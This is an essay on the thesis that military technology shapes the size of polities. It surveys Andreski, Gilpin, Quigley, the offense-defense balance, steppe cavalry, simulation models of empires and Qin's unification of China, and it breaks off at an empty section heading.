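# Military technology and the size of polities, from chariots to nuclear weapons and AI

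## The claim that weapons set the size of polities

A polity is any body that rules people and territory and commands its own armed force. City-states, lordships, kingdoms, empires and modern states are all polities, but they have differed greatly in size. In parts of Europe around 1100, a castle and the land around it were nearly a polity in themselves, while the Mongol empire of the thirteenth century stretched from the Pacific into eastern Europe. Scholars have explained such differences by geography, trade, taxation, religion and other factors. One old explanation is military technology. On this view, when weapons make attack easy, strong polities absorb weak ones until a region has only a few large ones (consolidation). When weapons make defense easy, small polities survive and large ones may break up (fragmentation).

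Most writers who claim that weapons set the size of polities have argued it for one period or one weapon, but three stated it as a general rule. Stanislav Andreski, a Polish-born British sociologist, devoted a chapter of *Military Organization and Society* (1954) to the size of political units. According to a post about the book on the blog Liberty and Power, *Stanislav Andreski*, the chapter argues that power generally concentrates where attack predominates over defense and tends to stay dispersed where societies put more weight on defense.

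The American political scientist Robert Gilpin (1981), in *War and Change in World Politics*, cited Andreski for the rule and restated it in economic terms. He argued that a state provides protection in exchange for revenue and expands as long as the revenue from new territory exceeds the cost of protecting it. Innovations that favor the offense lower that cost and "stimulate territorial expansion and the political consolidation of international systems." Better fortifications and heavier armor raise it and tend to keep borders where they are.

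The historian Carroll Quigley (1983), in *Introduction to Weapons Systems and Political Stability*, went further than either. When defensive power is dominant, he wrote, there is "a tendency for power units to grow smaller and more numerous". If it stays dominant long enough, the state dissolves and all authority becomes private. He thought this had happened in Europe around 1000 BC and again around AD 1000. He counted five offensive phases since the fourth millennium BC and matched each to an increase in the size of political units, from the first states to the "continental blocs" of the mid-twentieth century.

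Neither Gilpin nor Quigley thought that weapons alone set the size of polities. Gilpin pointed out that Roman armies had few technical advantages over their opponents and won through tactics, morale and the organization of the legion. Quigley listed weapons as one of five elements of force, along with organization, morale, communications and transport. The claim worth testing is therefore only that a change in weapons, other things being equal, changes the size at which polities can survive.

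### The offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance is how much force or money an attacker needs to take territory, compared with what the defender needs to hold it. Robert Jervis, the political scientist whose 1978 article made the idea central to the study of war, wrote that the offense has the advantage when it is "easier to destroy the other's army and take its territory" than to defend one's own. "Easier" can be expressed as a ratio of costs. If a town spends 100 on walls and a garrison, and an attacker must spend 300 to take it, the ratio is three to one in favor of the defense. If a new gun cuts the attacker's cost to 150, the balance shifts toward the offense, even though defending is still cheaper.

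Gilpin read the balance in this relative way, but he also offered another test, by which the defense is superior if the resources needed to capture a territory exceed its value. That test is harder to use because the result depends on the territory's value as well as its defenses. If a rich port and a poor village had identical walls, the defense would count as superior at the village but not at the port.

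A more serious confusion is to mistake one state's lead in a new weapon for an advantage to offense. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, defined the balance by the difference between what a state can expect from attacking and from defending. He added that judging a technology's effect on this balance requires assuming that both sides make the best use of it. A state that masters a weapon before its neighbors may win every war it starts, but that is a change in the balance of power, not the offense-defense balance. His example was German tank warfare in the 1930s. If the Germans would have done just as well had someone attacked them, the tank made Germany stronger but did little to favor attack over defense.

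Much of the historical case for the claim does not clearly separate a lead in weapons from a shift in the offense-defense balance. Gilpin, for example, describes the great eras of empire building as times when an innovation gave "one or another society" a massive superiority, which is a lead. The distinction matters because a lead ends when the neighbors catch up, while a shift in the balance remains after everyone has the weapon. Gilpin himself warned that such leads are often short-lived because enemies soon copy a simple weapon. He argued that only a weapon that depends on complex technology, or on a social discipline the enemy cannot attain, gives a lasting edge.

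Jack Levy, another political scientist, objected in 1984 that the notion covers too many things to be useful. The usages Fearon discusses partly support him. Some writers sort individual weapons into offensive and defensive ones. Others compare the forces each side needs, or mean the odds that a particular attacker will win. Stephen Van Evera, who also wrote on the causes of war, included diplomacy, so that states allying against an aggressor shift the balance toward defense. Fearon thought this came close to tautology, since it amounts to saying that war is less likely when states act to avoid it. Scholars have not settled the matter. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) still began with the question of whether a meaningful balance exists at all.

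A reasonable answer to Levy, at least for the size of polities, is to separate four effects of weapons instead of treating them as one variable. A weapon can change the offense-defense balance. It can create economies of scale in force, which give large polities an advantage when effective weapons or defenses have a high fixed cost. It can change the loss of strength with distance, the rate at which an army weakens as it moves away from its base. And it can arm either the ruler or the ruler's subjects. Any of the four can change while the others stay the same.

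### Cost, and who holds the weapon

Economies of scale favor large polities through fixed costs. If an effective siege train costs any ruler a million coins, it takes a tenth of a revenue of ten million but all of a revenue of one million. The same is true of an expensive fortress, so a technology that strengthens defense can still make small polities unable to survive. Gilpin's example was early modern Europe, where he thought neither feudal lords nor city-states could pay for artillery and standing armies on the new scale.

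High cost, however, does not always lead to larger polities. Gilpin also argued that heavy cavalry helped to keep feudal Europe divided because it was so expensive that no ruler could afford enough of it to conquer the others. The effect of an expensive weapon depends on whether at least one polity is rich enough to buy it in quantity. While bronze was the best metal for weapons, its price protected the wealthy civilizations of the Near East, because poorer peoples could not arm enough men to threaten them. Cheaper iron removed that protection.

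The question of who holds the weapon comes mostly from Quigley. He called a weapon "amateur" if an ordinary man could buy it with a year's savings or less and learn to use it in weeks or months, and "specialist" if it was expensive and took years to master. He dated the golden age of amateur weapons to about 1880, when an American could buy a Winchester rifle or a Colt revolver for not much more than a hundred dollars and no government had anything better. Quigley used the distinction chiefly to explain democracy and authoritarian rule, but it also bears on the size of polities. He defined defensive superiority as the ability to say "No" to an order and to sustain that "No", which a subject can do to a ruler just as a small kingdom can to an invader. Expensive weapons don't necessarily favor the ruler. By Quigley's estimate, fewer than one man in a hundred could afford a castle around 1100,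 but those who could were often the king's own vassals.

Treating the variables separately helps explain some puzzling cases. Quigley noted that better firearms strengthened the defense between 1815 and 1865, which by itself should have preserved small states such as Bavaria, Hanover and Modena. Railways and the telegraph had the opposite effect, and he argued that they made possible the rapid German victories of 1866 and 1870. However, with four variables to choose from, a historian can explain almost any outcome after the event.

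### Strength and distance

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Boulding introduced the loss-of-strength gradient, the rate at which a state's military and political power falls with distance from its home base. Pickering (2012), in *Proximity, maps and conflict*, quotes Boulding's summary, "the further, the weaker", and reproduces one of his diagrams, which plots strength against distance, with a line sloping down from each state's home. If state A's line is still above state B's when it reaches B's home, where B is strongest, then B is not what Boulding calls "unconditionally viable". It survives only as long as A leaves it alone.

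An invented example puts numbers on this. State A has a strength of 100 at home and loses 0.1 for every kilometer that its army marches. State B has a strength of 60 at its capital. If A only needs to match B in order to conquer it, A can afford to lose 40 on the way and can therefore take B from up to 400 km. If B's walls oblige an attacker to bring 1.5 times the defender's strength, A must arrive with 90, can lose only 10, and has a reach of 100 km. If B has no such walls and better transport halves A's loss to 0.05 per kilometer, the reach becomes 800 km. In general:

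reach = (A's home strength − required ratio × B's strength) ÷ loss per kilometer

Differences in reach become much larger differences in area, because the area of a circle grows with the square of its radius.

| Strength A must bring, relative to B | Loss per km | Reach | Area within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 400 km | 503,000 km², about the size of Spain |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 100 km | 31,000 km², about the size of Belgium |
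| 1.0 | 0.05 | 800 km | 2,000,000 km², about the size of Mexico |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 200 km | 126,000 km², a little less than England |

The same calculation covers the other variables. The required ratio is the offense-defense balance, and if it is above about 1.67, A cannot take B even from next door, however good its roads. Economies of scale raise A's home strength relative to B's. Who holds the weapons matters mainly after the victory, because it affects whether the next conquest is harder or easier. If B's people are armed and A must leave 10 of its strength behind as a garrison, A's reach against another state like B, with no walls to overcome, falls from 400 km to 300 km. If A can instead recruit B's soldiers and add 30 to its own strength, its reach grows to 700 km.

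Real distances are less regular. Gilpin attributed the great empires along rivers and around the Mediterranean to cheap water transport, and he treated the grasslands of the Mongols and the deserts of the Arabs as seas, with horses in place of ships. Quigley, by contrast, argued that the English Channel was such an obstacle to Hitler that the way to London looked shorter through Moscow.

Distance can also keep two strong powers apart. Quigley imagined the United States in 1941 with a power of 100 at Omaha and Japan with 60 at Tokyo, both losing power with distance at the same rate. The two were equal along a line in the Pacific, much nearer to Japan, and neither could sensibly give the other orders beyond it. The American sphere ended at that line, although the United States was stronger overall.

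The gradient's main weakness is that strength, the quantity on its vertical axis, is hard to measure. Pickering notes that Boulding thought measuring it was difficult but feasible in 1962, and "virtually impossible" by 1989. Researchers still use the gradient. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, argues that those who forget it misjudge the relative power of states. *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict*, a working paper, combines the gradient with economies of scale in a formal model and an experiment. In the experiment, raising the fixed cost of entering a conflict made players more likely to end up with exclusive territories, as the model had predicted. This result supports the logic of the argument but cannot show that any historical empire grew for this reason.

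### Internal and external consolidation

Polities merge in two ways. A ruler can subdue the lords and towns within the realm, which is internal consolidation, or one polity can absorb its neighbors, which is external consolidation. Gilpin conflated the two when he grouped feudal lords with city-states as losers from expensive artillery. Many of the lords already had a king above them, at least in name, while a city-state might have none.

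A new weapon can help a king consolidate his own realm without helping him conquer his neighbors. Suppose a king has a strength of 100, with the same loss of 0.1 per kilometer, and a rebellious lord has a strength of 10. The lord's castle forces an attacker to bring twelve times the defender's strength, so the king would need 120. If cannon reduce the requirement to three times, the king needs only 30 and can defeat the lord from up to 700 km away. A neighboring king with a strength of 100 remains out of reach, because defeating him would require 300 even with cannon.

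These figures are also invented, but two other reasons support the same conclusion. The neighbor can buy cannon too, while the lord probably cannot, and other kings may come to the neighbor's aid. This is called balancing, in which states arm themselves or form alliances to stop the strongest from absorbing the rest.

Internal consolidation produces a territorial state, which rules a continuous territory of many towns directly from one center. Its borders may be exactly those of the old kingdom, in which case a map that shows only kingdoms would look the same. The number of polities has still fallen, because each lord with his own army counted as a polity.

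### What would count as evidence

The claim that weapons set the size of polities can be tested only if the offense-defense balance is measured independently of that size. Inferring a strong offense from large empires, then using the strong offense to explain those empires, is circular. Fearon proposed judging the balance from the wars themselves. Long wars of attrition with few decisive battles between roughly equal opponents indicate that defense dominates, and short wars with decisive battles indicate that offense does. This test does not depend on how many polities exist, so its results can serve as a check on the claim.

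Fearon's own use of the test shows why plausible theories need to be checked. He found that Europe fought less often between 1815 and 1914 than between 1648 and 1789, although by his measure the offense was stronger in the later period. This counts against the theory, held by many scholars, that a strong offense makes war more likely. That theory had seemed as obvious as the claim that weapons set the size of states, which his result does not test.

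The first thing to check is whether the weapon was in use before the polities merged, and not too long before. Quigley allowed a lag of anything from a generation to a century, and almost any merger will follow some invention within a century. He also readily dismissed cases that did not fit. His latest offensive phase culminated around 1950, while scores of new states were appearing after 1945, and he called many of these "pseudo-states" that could not defend their frontiers. Even if they could not, a rule that discounts such states no longer predicts how many states there will be. Records of particular sieges and campaigns are better evidence than matching dates, because they can show that a weapon brought down a stronghold and that its owner lost independence as a result.

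Comparison across regions is a stronger test. If the claim is right, regions that acquired the same weapon at different dates should each have consolidated after it arrived, and regions that never acquired it should have changed less. A region that acquired the weapon but stayed divided counts against the claim, unless a difference in transport, cost or the arming of subjects explains the exception and can be established without looking at the outcome.

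Causes other than weapons may also explain the size of polities. Gilpin linked the fragmentation of Europe in the 1920s to the machine gun and the trench. But the Habsburg, Ottoman and Romanov empires had just collapsed, and the peacemakers of 1919–1923 drew new states along national lines. Quigley believed that those treaties themselves reflected the stalemate of 1916. He may be right, but the dates alone aren't enough to tell. Balancing among great powers is another possible cause. Quigley used diplomacy to explain both why Belgium survived and why Poland disappeared between 1772 and 1795. In his account, Belgium could never have held off Germany alone, but at least one of its great neighbors would always help it against another. Poland disappeared because Prussia, Russia and Austria agreed to divide it.

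The size of a polity may also affect its weapons. Fearon conceded that military technology depends partly on what states choose to do, since they can pay for research. A king who already rules a large territory can pay for more guns, so large kingdoms and heavy artillery would appear together even if no king had ever used artillery to conquer territory.

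## Chariots, cavalry and the first large empires

The war chariot reached the kingdoms of the Near East around 1700 BC and dominated their battles until about 1200 BC. It was a light cart with two spoked wheels, pulled by two horses and carrying a driver and an archer. Older war wagons had solid wheels and were too heavy to maneuver at speed. A chariot crew could come within bowshot of foot soldiers, shoot, and drive away before the soldiers could reach them. The archer usually used a composite bow of wood, horn and sinew, which was short enough to handle in a cart and outranged a plain wooden bow.

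Chariots were expensive. In the biblical Book of Kings, a chariot from Egypt costs 600 shekels of silver and a horse 150, so a chariot with its pair cost 900. The Book of Exodus values a slave at 30 shekels. Both texts are later than the Bronze Age, but they suggest the order of magnitude. The British archaeologist Stuart Piggott estimated that one team needed the yield of eight to ten acres of good grain land, so the horses for 1,000 chariots needed the yield of 32 to 40 square kilometers. They also needed long training. A manual by Kikkuli, a horse trainer from the kingdom of Mitanni in northern Syria, sets out a program of about seven months.

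Chariots required carpenters, bronze workers, stables and grain stores, which few people outside a palace could bring together. Clay tablets from the palace of Knossos on Crete list chariot frames, wheels, and the horses and body armor that named men had received. In Syria and Mitanni, chariot fighters formed a privileged class, the *maryannu*. The chariot was thus what Quigley called a specialist weapon, and it gave any ruler with a palace a large advantage over villagers and herders.

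Economies of scale in force gave palaces an advantage over villages, but it is less clear whether chariots also made kingdoms larger. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) argues that they did. It notes that the Hittite kingdom in Anatolia and the Shang kingdom in China were about ten times the size of earlier states, and that Egypt in this period passed a million square kilometers. But the paper's index of social scale, which combines territory, population and the size of the largest city, stagnated for the three largest polities during the second millennium BC. The dates also weaken the Chinese case, because chariots appeared there only around 1200 BC, when the Shang had already ruled for centuries. In Canaan, dozens of small kings under Egyptian overlordship kept their own chariots, so chariots did not necessarily give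 one palace power over another. One of these kings, the ruler of Jerusalem, wrote to the pharaoh to ask for a garrison of fifty men.

### Drews and the end of the chariot kingdoms

Within about fifty years around 1200 BC, most of the great palaces and many cities of Greece, Anatolia, Syria and Canaan burned or lost their inhabitants. The Hittite empire disappeared, and Egypt survived but soon lost its possessions in Canaan. The historian Robert Drews proposed a military explanation in *The End of the Bronze Age* (1993). He argued that the kingdoms had come to depend on chariots for defense, and that their infantry were mostly auxiliaries, many foreign, who ran alongside the chariots and finished off fallen crews. In his account, raiders from the hills and coasts discovered that foot soldiers in large numbers could defeat chariot armies without chariots of their own. They wounded the horses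 with javelins, then fought at close quarters with a new long sword that could cut as well as thrust. A palace that lost its chariots had little other defense, and the raiders sacked it.

If Drews was right, this case counts against the simple rule that easy attack produces large polities. Attack became easier and more people could afford effective weapons, yet polities fragmented. The raiders could destroy a palace, but they lacked the scribes and stores to rule its territory.

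Archaeologists have raised several objections to Drews's account, in which raiders defeated chariot armies. Mary Littauer and Joost Crouwel, specialists in ancient vehicles, replied in 1996 that there was little evidence of massed chariot archery in Greece, where the ground is rough and chariots may mainly have carried warriors to the fight. If so, the Greek palaces had no massed chariot archers for the raiders to defeat. Chariots also remained in use. Egyptian reliefs show them in the land battle that Ramesses III won against the raiders known as the Sea Peoples, and an Assyrian king recorded that his enemies had nearly 4,000 at Qarqar in Syria in 853 BC.

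The palaces may also have fallen for other reasons. Using the rings of ancient junipers, Sturt Manning and colleagues found in 2023 that central Anatolia had a severe drought from about 1198 to 1196 BC, close to the end of the Hittite empire. Excavators of the Hittite capital think the court had left before the city burned. Eric Cline, in *1177 BC* (2014), argued that drought, famine, earthquakes, rebellion, invasion and the loss of trade acted together. No contemporary text describes foot soldiers destroying a palace's chariot army, so the new tactics remain one plausible cause among several, though Drews's explanation may well be right for some palaces.

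### Mounted archers and the jump after 600 BC

People rode horses long before they fought from horseback in large numbers. Around 1000 BC, tribes on the grasslands north of the Black and Caspian Seas combined riding with a powerful short bow and the tactics to use it. A mounted archer needed no cart, driver or palace workshop, and his horse could live on grass. Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World*, notes that the bow took a year to make and needed a glue made from the swim bladders of fish, which were supplied by the region's rivers. The difficulty of making the bow may be one reason mounted archery took about 500 years to spread across the steppe.

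Farming states at first had no good way to counter nomadic horse archers. The states' armies existed to take and hold land, but the steppe had no towns to capture and little food for troops, and the nomads withdrew when an army advanced. When the nomads attacked, they usually wanted goods more than territory, and many states paid them. Horse archery shifted the offense-defense balance in favor of raiders, but it did not make farmland much easier to hold.

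Peter Turchin argued in a 2009 article that this pressure created the large empires. Farming communities near the steppe faced an enemy that none could resist alone, so those that combined, by agreement or by force, did better. A larger farming state was also a richer target, and the nomads had to form larger confederations to extort it. Because each side grew in response to the other, Turchin calls them "mirror empires", such as Persia and the Scythians, or Han China and the Xiongnu. The steppe threat is also one explanation for why China was so often united. Turchin counted more than sixty empires before 1800 that exceeded a million square kilometers, and over 90% of them arose in or next to the belt of dry country between the Sahara and the Gobi.

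The dates fit reasonably well. The largest polities of the Old World quadrupled in size within 200 years around 600 BC, according to Bennett's figures. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues report that empires of this new size appeared in each major region of Eurasia three or four centuries after cavalry did. The maximum size of empires then stayed near three million square kilometers for almost two thousand years.

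Horses may also have enlarged empires more directly. In a blog post, Turchin argues that their mobility mattered more than the shock of a cavalry charge, because imperial armies had to fight very far from home. Athens, for example, is nearly 3,000 km from the Persian capital at Persepolis. While a shared threat gives people a reason to accept a larger state, better transport lets a ruler impose one by reducing how much strength an army loses with distance. The distinction matters for Persia, because Cyrus built the empire by conquering Media, Lydia and Babylon, and fear of nomads doesn't by itself explain why those kingdoms fell to one conqueror when they could have allied.

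### The 2013 simulation

Turchin, Thomas Currie and two colleagues turned the argument into a computer simulation in *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013). They divided Africa and Eurasia into squares of 100 by 100 km and recorded each square's average elevation and whether it was desert, steppe or farmland. The simulation starts in 1500 BC, with every farming square as its own polity, and runs for 3,000 years in two-year steps.

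Each square can have two kinds of traits. The first is military technologies, which squares next to the steppe have from the start and which spread gradually to the rest. The second is "ultrasocial" traits, institutions that help large numbers of strangers cooperate. These appear rarely by chance and disappear more often, so they stay scarce unless something favors them.

In the simulation, war spreads ultrasocial traits, which are institutions that help large groups cooperate. Polities attack neighboring squares at random, and the outcome depends on each side's size and number of ultrasocial traits. After a conquest, the winner's traits may replace the loser's. More advanced military technology makes this replacement more likely, but it does not make battles easier to win. Large polities tend to break up, but less often if they have many ultrasocial traits. As horse warfare spreads from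 the steppe, wars therefore become more destructive, cooperative institutions survive and spread through conquest, and large states become stable.

The simulation accounted for 65% of the variation in how often each square of the map had belonged to a large state in real history. Removing the spread of military technology from the simulation lowered this figure to 16%, while removing elevation lowered it only to 48%.

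Madge, Colavizza and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the model in *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World* and obtained a similar fit. They also found that it reproduces averages but not actual empires. In a typical run, the territory of the Roman empire is divided in AD 100 among a few larger polities and a great many that cover only one or a few squares. One reason is that each polity has at least a 5% chance of breaking up in every two-year step, so no more than about 8% would last a century.

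Madge and colleagues' most interesting experiment changed how polities choose their targets, which they do at random in the original model. When polities were more likely to attack weak neighbors, large states spread almost everywhere, including parts of Africa where few existed historically, and the model's fit to the historical record dropped sharply.

| Period | Variation explained, 2013 model | Replication by Madge and colleagues | Replication with weak neighbors as preferred targets |
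|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–500 BC | 56% | 66% | 22% |
| 500 BC–AD 500 | 65% | 66% | 39% |
| AD 500–1500 | 48% | 49% | 26% |

In this version of the model, starting military technology at random places on the map gave much the same result as starting it on the steppe. The altered model fits history worse, so this does not refute Turchin. But the steppe's importance in his model depends on simulated rulers not looking for weak neighbors, which is a concern because real rulers do.

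Bennett had other criticisms of the 2013 model. It applies pressure along the whole steppe from 1500 BC, about five centuries before mounted archers became a serious threat and a thousand years before they reached the steppe's eastern end. It fills the map with thousands of tiny, short-lived states that do not appear in the historical record. It also does not reproduce the sharp rise in the size of states after 600 BC, the event that most needs explaining.

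### Bennett's model of supply and civil war

Bennett dropped the ultrasocial traits and modeled armies and their supplies. Each farming state has a fixed depot and a class of warriors who live off its farmers. The main parameter, *s*, is the number of fighting men that one supply officer can support per 100 km. Since supply officers also eat, a distant campaign needs more of them to feed the others, and the number of fighters falls almost exponentially with distance. A simplified version of the rule is:

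share of the army that can fight = (*s* ÷ (*s* + 1)) ^ (distance in km ÷ 100)

With *s* at 1.1, Bennett's starting value for farming states, 52% of an army can fight 100 km from its depot, but only 4% can fight at 500 km. With *s* at 2.1, the highest value he gives to nomad confederations, the shares are 68% and 14%. In this simplified version, a state with the higher value can deliver the same share of its army about two-thirds farther away, over nearly three times the area.

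In the simulation, a state annexes a region when it can bring 20% more warriors there than the state that holds it. The winner loses a tenth of the warriors it sent, the loser loses four-fifths, and the loser's survivors join the winner. The 20% requirement stays the same from 1500 BC to AD 1500, so the offense-defense balance never changes. Empires grow because *s* rises, which means their armies can fight farther from home.

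Nomads make *s* rise. Cavalry appears north of the Black and Caspian Seas in 1000 BC and spreads across the steppe at about 10 km a year. A tribe with cavalry can extort farming states within 200 km, and these states respond by improving their own *s*. Their neighbors then face a stronger rival and improve theirs, so *s* rises far beyond the nomads' range. Once the states that a tribe can extort have a combined population of more than six million, tribes form a confederation that reaches 550 km into farmland and puts more pressure on the states there.

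In the model, a state's warrior class keeps growing after the state can no longer expand. When the class reaches 85% of the number its land can support, the state splits in two and the halves fight a civil war. Each half has its own depot, so regions that were too far from the old center may now be close to a new one. Bennett found that new states spread across the map this way. About 30% of all states end in such a split and the rest fall to neighbors, but the largest empires, which are too strong for any neighbor to conquer, all end by splitting.

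Over 32 runs the model accounted for 73% of the variation in where large polities existed, and it reproduced the jump around 600 BC. Without nomads, no very large states arose. Bennett then let every state improve slowly as world population grew, with no nomads to push them. Eurasia filled with fairly large states of equal strength, and none came to dominate. An earlier version of his model, which doubled the military efficiency of all farming states at once in 700 BC, also failed to produce several of the largest empires. In the simulation, very large empires need some states to improve before others, which supports the distinction between a lead and a general advance in weapons.

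However, this result comes from a model that assumes the steppe's role. Bennett inferred from the real sizes of states that *s* must have roughly doubled after 600 BC, and he then made the nomads the cause of the increase in the model. He chose the six-million threshold because it produced the first confederation and the Persian empire at about the right dates, so the match in western Asia isn't independent evidence. East Asia is a better test, since the same threshold produces a confederation there around 200 BC, close to the actual date of the Xiongnu. But this depends on when the first Chinese states appear in the simulation. If they start in 1500 BC instead of 1200 BC, the confederation appears 300 years too early.

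Removing the nomads also removes the model's only source of uneven improvement. A lead that began within a farming state, such as Assyria with its standing army, might have had the same effect. Transport is essential too. Bennett had to make travel across the Mediterranean and the Near Eastern deserts 30% as difficult as normal overland travel, and without these easier routes large states remained much rarer in the west until after AD 500.

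For the period after AD 500, the model predicts a few very large empires in Europe and India, as in east Asia, but Europe and India had many smaller states. It also leaves out nomads' conquests of farmland, so it misses the Mongol empire, the largest empire that began on the steppe.

### The Seshat studies

Simulations can show that an explanation is coherent, but deciding between explanations takes data. Turchin and others built the Seshat Global History Databank for this purpose, recording features of past societies century by century. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) used it to study what drives military technology itself. They scored 373 polities in 35 areas of the world on 46 items, such as types of armor, bows and fortifications, and tested which conditions in one century predicted a higher score in the next.

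World population, closeness to the Silk Roads, and the arrival of iron and cavalry all predicted a society's military technology score. The size and administrative sophistication of the polity made no consistent difference. This reduces but does not remove the worry that large states might cause advanced weapons instead of the reverse, because the score records whether a society used a weapon and not how many it had. A king with 3,000 chariots would get the same score as one with thirty.

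The 2022 study reversed the question and asked what makes societies larger and more complex. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues compared 17 possible causes, including irrigation, trade, class divisions and belief in punishing gods, and tried more than 100,000 combinations of them. The strongest predictor was the combined spread of iron and cavalry, followed by the productivity and age of local farming. For social scale, the best model was:

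scale in the next century = −0.24 + 1.2 × scale − 0.04 × scale² + 0.10 × farm productivity + 0.00002 × years of farming + 0.16 × iron and cavalry

Scale is logarithmic, so one point is a tenfold increase. The last variable goes from 0, for a society with neither iron nor cavalry, to 2, for one with both. The arrival of iron and cavalry adds 0.32 points within a century, or roughly a doubling. Growth then continues for some centuries until the squared term stops it at a new level. The largest empires show this pattern of a jump followed by a long plateau.

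Iron and cavalry spread at similar times, and iron also made better plows and axes, so part of their effect on the size of polities may come from farming. The study's evidence for the role of horses is that the delay between cavalry and the first very large empire was similar everywhere, while the delay after iron varied much more. The overall score for military technology predicted more layers of hierarchy and more elaborate government, but its effect on scale was not statistically significant. The evidence for an effect on scale is therefore specific to iron and cavalry. The overall score also combines defenses such as walls with weapons such as swords, so it can't measure whether attack or defense had the advantage.

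Geography makes it hard to isolate the effect of even that package. Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020), in *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe predict the evolution of…*, used a separate statistical method and found that large societies tended to arise where farming was old and the steppe was near. But the Silk Roads ran through the farmland just south of the steppe, so regions close to the nomads were usually also close to the main routes for goods and ideas. Distance from the steppe therefore partly measures both.

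Critics have also questioned the data. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, reviewed 127 works in the field and found that Turchin was an author of more than a third and that 30% engaged with Seshat. They also recall a 2019 *Nature* study based on Seshat that its authors retracted in 2021. Other researchers had shown that most of the relevant entries were missing and that the study had treated the gaps as evidence of absence, which reversed the result. The 2021 and 2022 studies used a better method, filling gaps in their explanatory variables with a range of statistical estimates, but they still rely on the same kind of expert coding.

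Turchin restated the theory in a 2025 book, *The Great Holocene Transformation*, and several scholars replied. In *Cliodynamics and State Origins Theory* (2026), Kradin, a specialist on nomads who co-authored both Seshat studies, reviews the book critically. He compares its conclusions with another database and finds support for the view that states formed in several ways. He also gives weight to the decimal system of the steppe peoples, who organized their armies in tens, hundreds and thousands. If this system mattered as much as the horse, some of the effect attributed to cavalry in the models came from organization.

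The Americas, which had no horses before 1500, offer a comparison outside Eurasia. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues note that the Aztecs had effective weapons and a capital as populous as the largest cities of the Spanish king's empire, yet controlled less than 30,000 square kilometers, about the area of Belgium. Their armies and supplies moved on foot. After the Spanish brought horses, the Comanche built a mounted confederation on the Great Plains in the eighteenth century that resembled those of the Eurasian steppe. Both cases fit the theory, but the Inca empire fits it poorly, because it passed a million square kilometers without horses. The 2022 study suggests that llamas provided the transport. Scheidel (2026), who otherwise admires this research, replies in *Toward a New Universal History?* that llamas explain little about how an empire became so large and diverse. Llamas carry only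 light loads and no riders, and the Inca faced no mounted nomads.

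## How Qin united China by 221 BC

In 771 BC an attack by neighboring peoples ended the power of the Zhou kings, who had granted most of northern China to relatives and allies. The kings kept their title, but these lords now ruled as they pleased. The *Zuozhuan*, the main chronicle of the next three centuries (the Spring and Autumn period), names roughly 150 states, many of them little more than a walled town and its fields. By the middle of the fifth century BC about twenty remained. By the early third century seven held nearly all the land: Qin, Chu, Qi, Yan, Zhao, Wei and Han. In 221 BC Qin conquered the last of its six rivals.

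People at the time noticed that the number of states was falling. Lü Buwei, a chancellor of Qin, asked why tens of thousands of states around 2200 BC had become 3,000 by about 1600 BC and only a handful in his own day (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023, *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*). His early figures are legend, but better evidence suggests that many states disappeared quite early. Han Fei, a philosopher of the third century BC, credited one duke of Qi with annexing 30 states and one king of Chu with 26, and both rulers had died by 590 BC.

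### From chariots to conscripts

In the seventh century BC, nobles did much of the fighting. A chariot carried a driver, an archer and a man with a long-handled bronze blade, and foot soldiers followed behind. At Chengpu in 632 BC, one of the largest battles of the period, the state of Jin fielded 700 chariots. Infantry became more important as armies fought in hills and marshes where chariots could not go. In 541 BC a Jin commander made his chariot crews fight on foot against hill peoples and, according to the chronicle, beheaded a man who refused.

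By the fourth century BC, armies widely used the crossbow, which suited infantry. A bronze trigger held the string back while the soldier aimed, so a farmer could learn to shoot in weeks, whereas learning to use a bow well took years. Iron probably mattered more on farms than in battle. Cast-iron hoes and plowshares helped farmers clear land and feed more people, but nearly all the weapons found with the First Emperor's terracotta army are bronze. Soldiers' graves in Yan, a state that Qin conquered, contain more iron weapons.

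Ancient writers report armies of several hundred thousand men by the third century BC. The numbers are probably inflated, but armies had grown and could now surround a city for a year or more. Rulers also walled their frontiers. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, note that Qin, Zhao and Yan, the three states next to the steppe, built long walls that Qin later joined into the first Great Wall. Other states built walls against each other.

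### Shang Yang's reforms

Qin lay in the far west and for centuries was weaker than the other leading states. Between 419 and 385 BC it lost a large and valuable stretch of land along the Yellow River to Wei. In 356 BC its ruler adopted the program of Shang Yang, a minister who had served in Wei and took many of his ideas from it.

Shang Yang began with a register of households. Officials grouped families in fives and tens, and members of a group had to report each other's crimes or share the punishment. A family with two or more grown sons living at home paid double tax, which encouraged the sons to set up their own households. Each new household owed tax and service directly to the state.

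The state also gave land to the men on the register. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), the political scientist Victoria Hui writes that Qin did this to encourage production and then taxed almost everything above subsistence. She cites one estimate that the tax took nearly two-thirds of a household's output, though nobody has studied the total burden systematically. The men also owed labor and military service.

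Qin used ranks to give its soldiers a reason to fight. According to the *Book of Lord Shang*, a collection of texts by Shang Yang and his followers, a soldier who brought back the head of an armored enemy rose one rank and received about 4.6 hectares of farmland, a house plot and a servant. The officers of a hundred-man unit earned promotion if the unit took 33 heads. Members of the ruling family who had no military merit lost their noble status. Qin seems to have applied these rules. Legal texts that archaeologists excavated in 1975 from the grave of a Qin official include a case in which two soldiers claimed the same head.

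In 350 BC Shang Yang grouped Qin's towns and villages into counties, 31 of them by one ancient count. The ruler appointed each county's magistrate and could dismiss him. Magistrates kept the registers, collected the grain and called up the men. A hereditary lord in the same position could have kept the men at home or led them against the ruler, so the counties consolidated the ruler's power within Qin.

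Together these measures let Qin conscript its population without any lord's consent. If each of the 31 counties had 10,000 households (an invented figure) and each sent one man, the army would number 310,000. In 260 BC, during a long battle with Zhao at Changping, the king of Qin traveled to a district near the front, raised every man there by one rank and called up all males over fifteen to cut off the Zhao army's supplies. The army starved and surrendered. The historian Sima Qian, writing about 150 years later, put Zhao's losses at 450,000, a figure few historians accept literally.

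### Conquest and collapse

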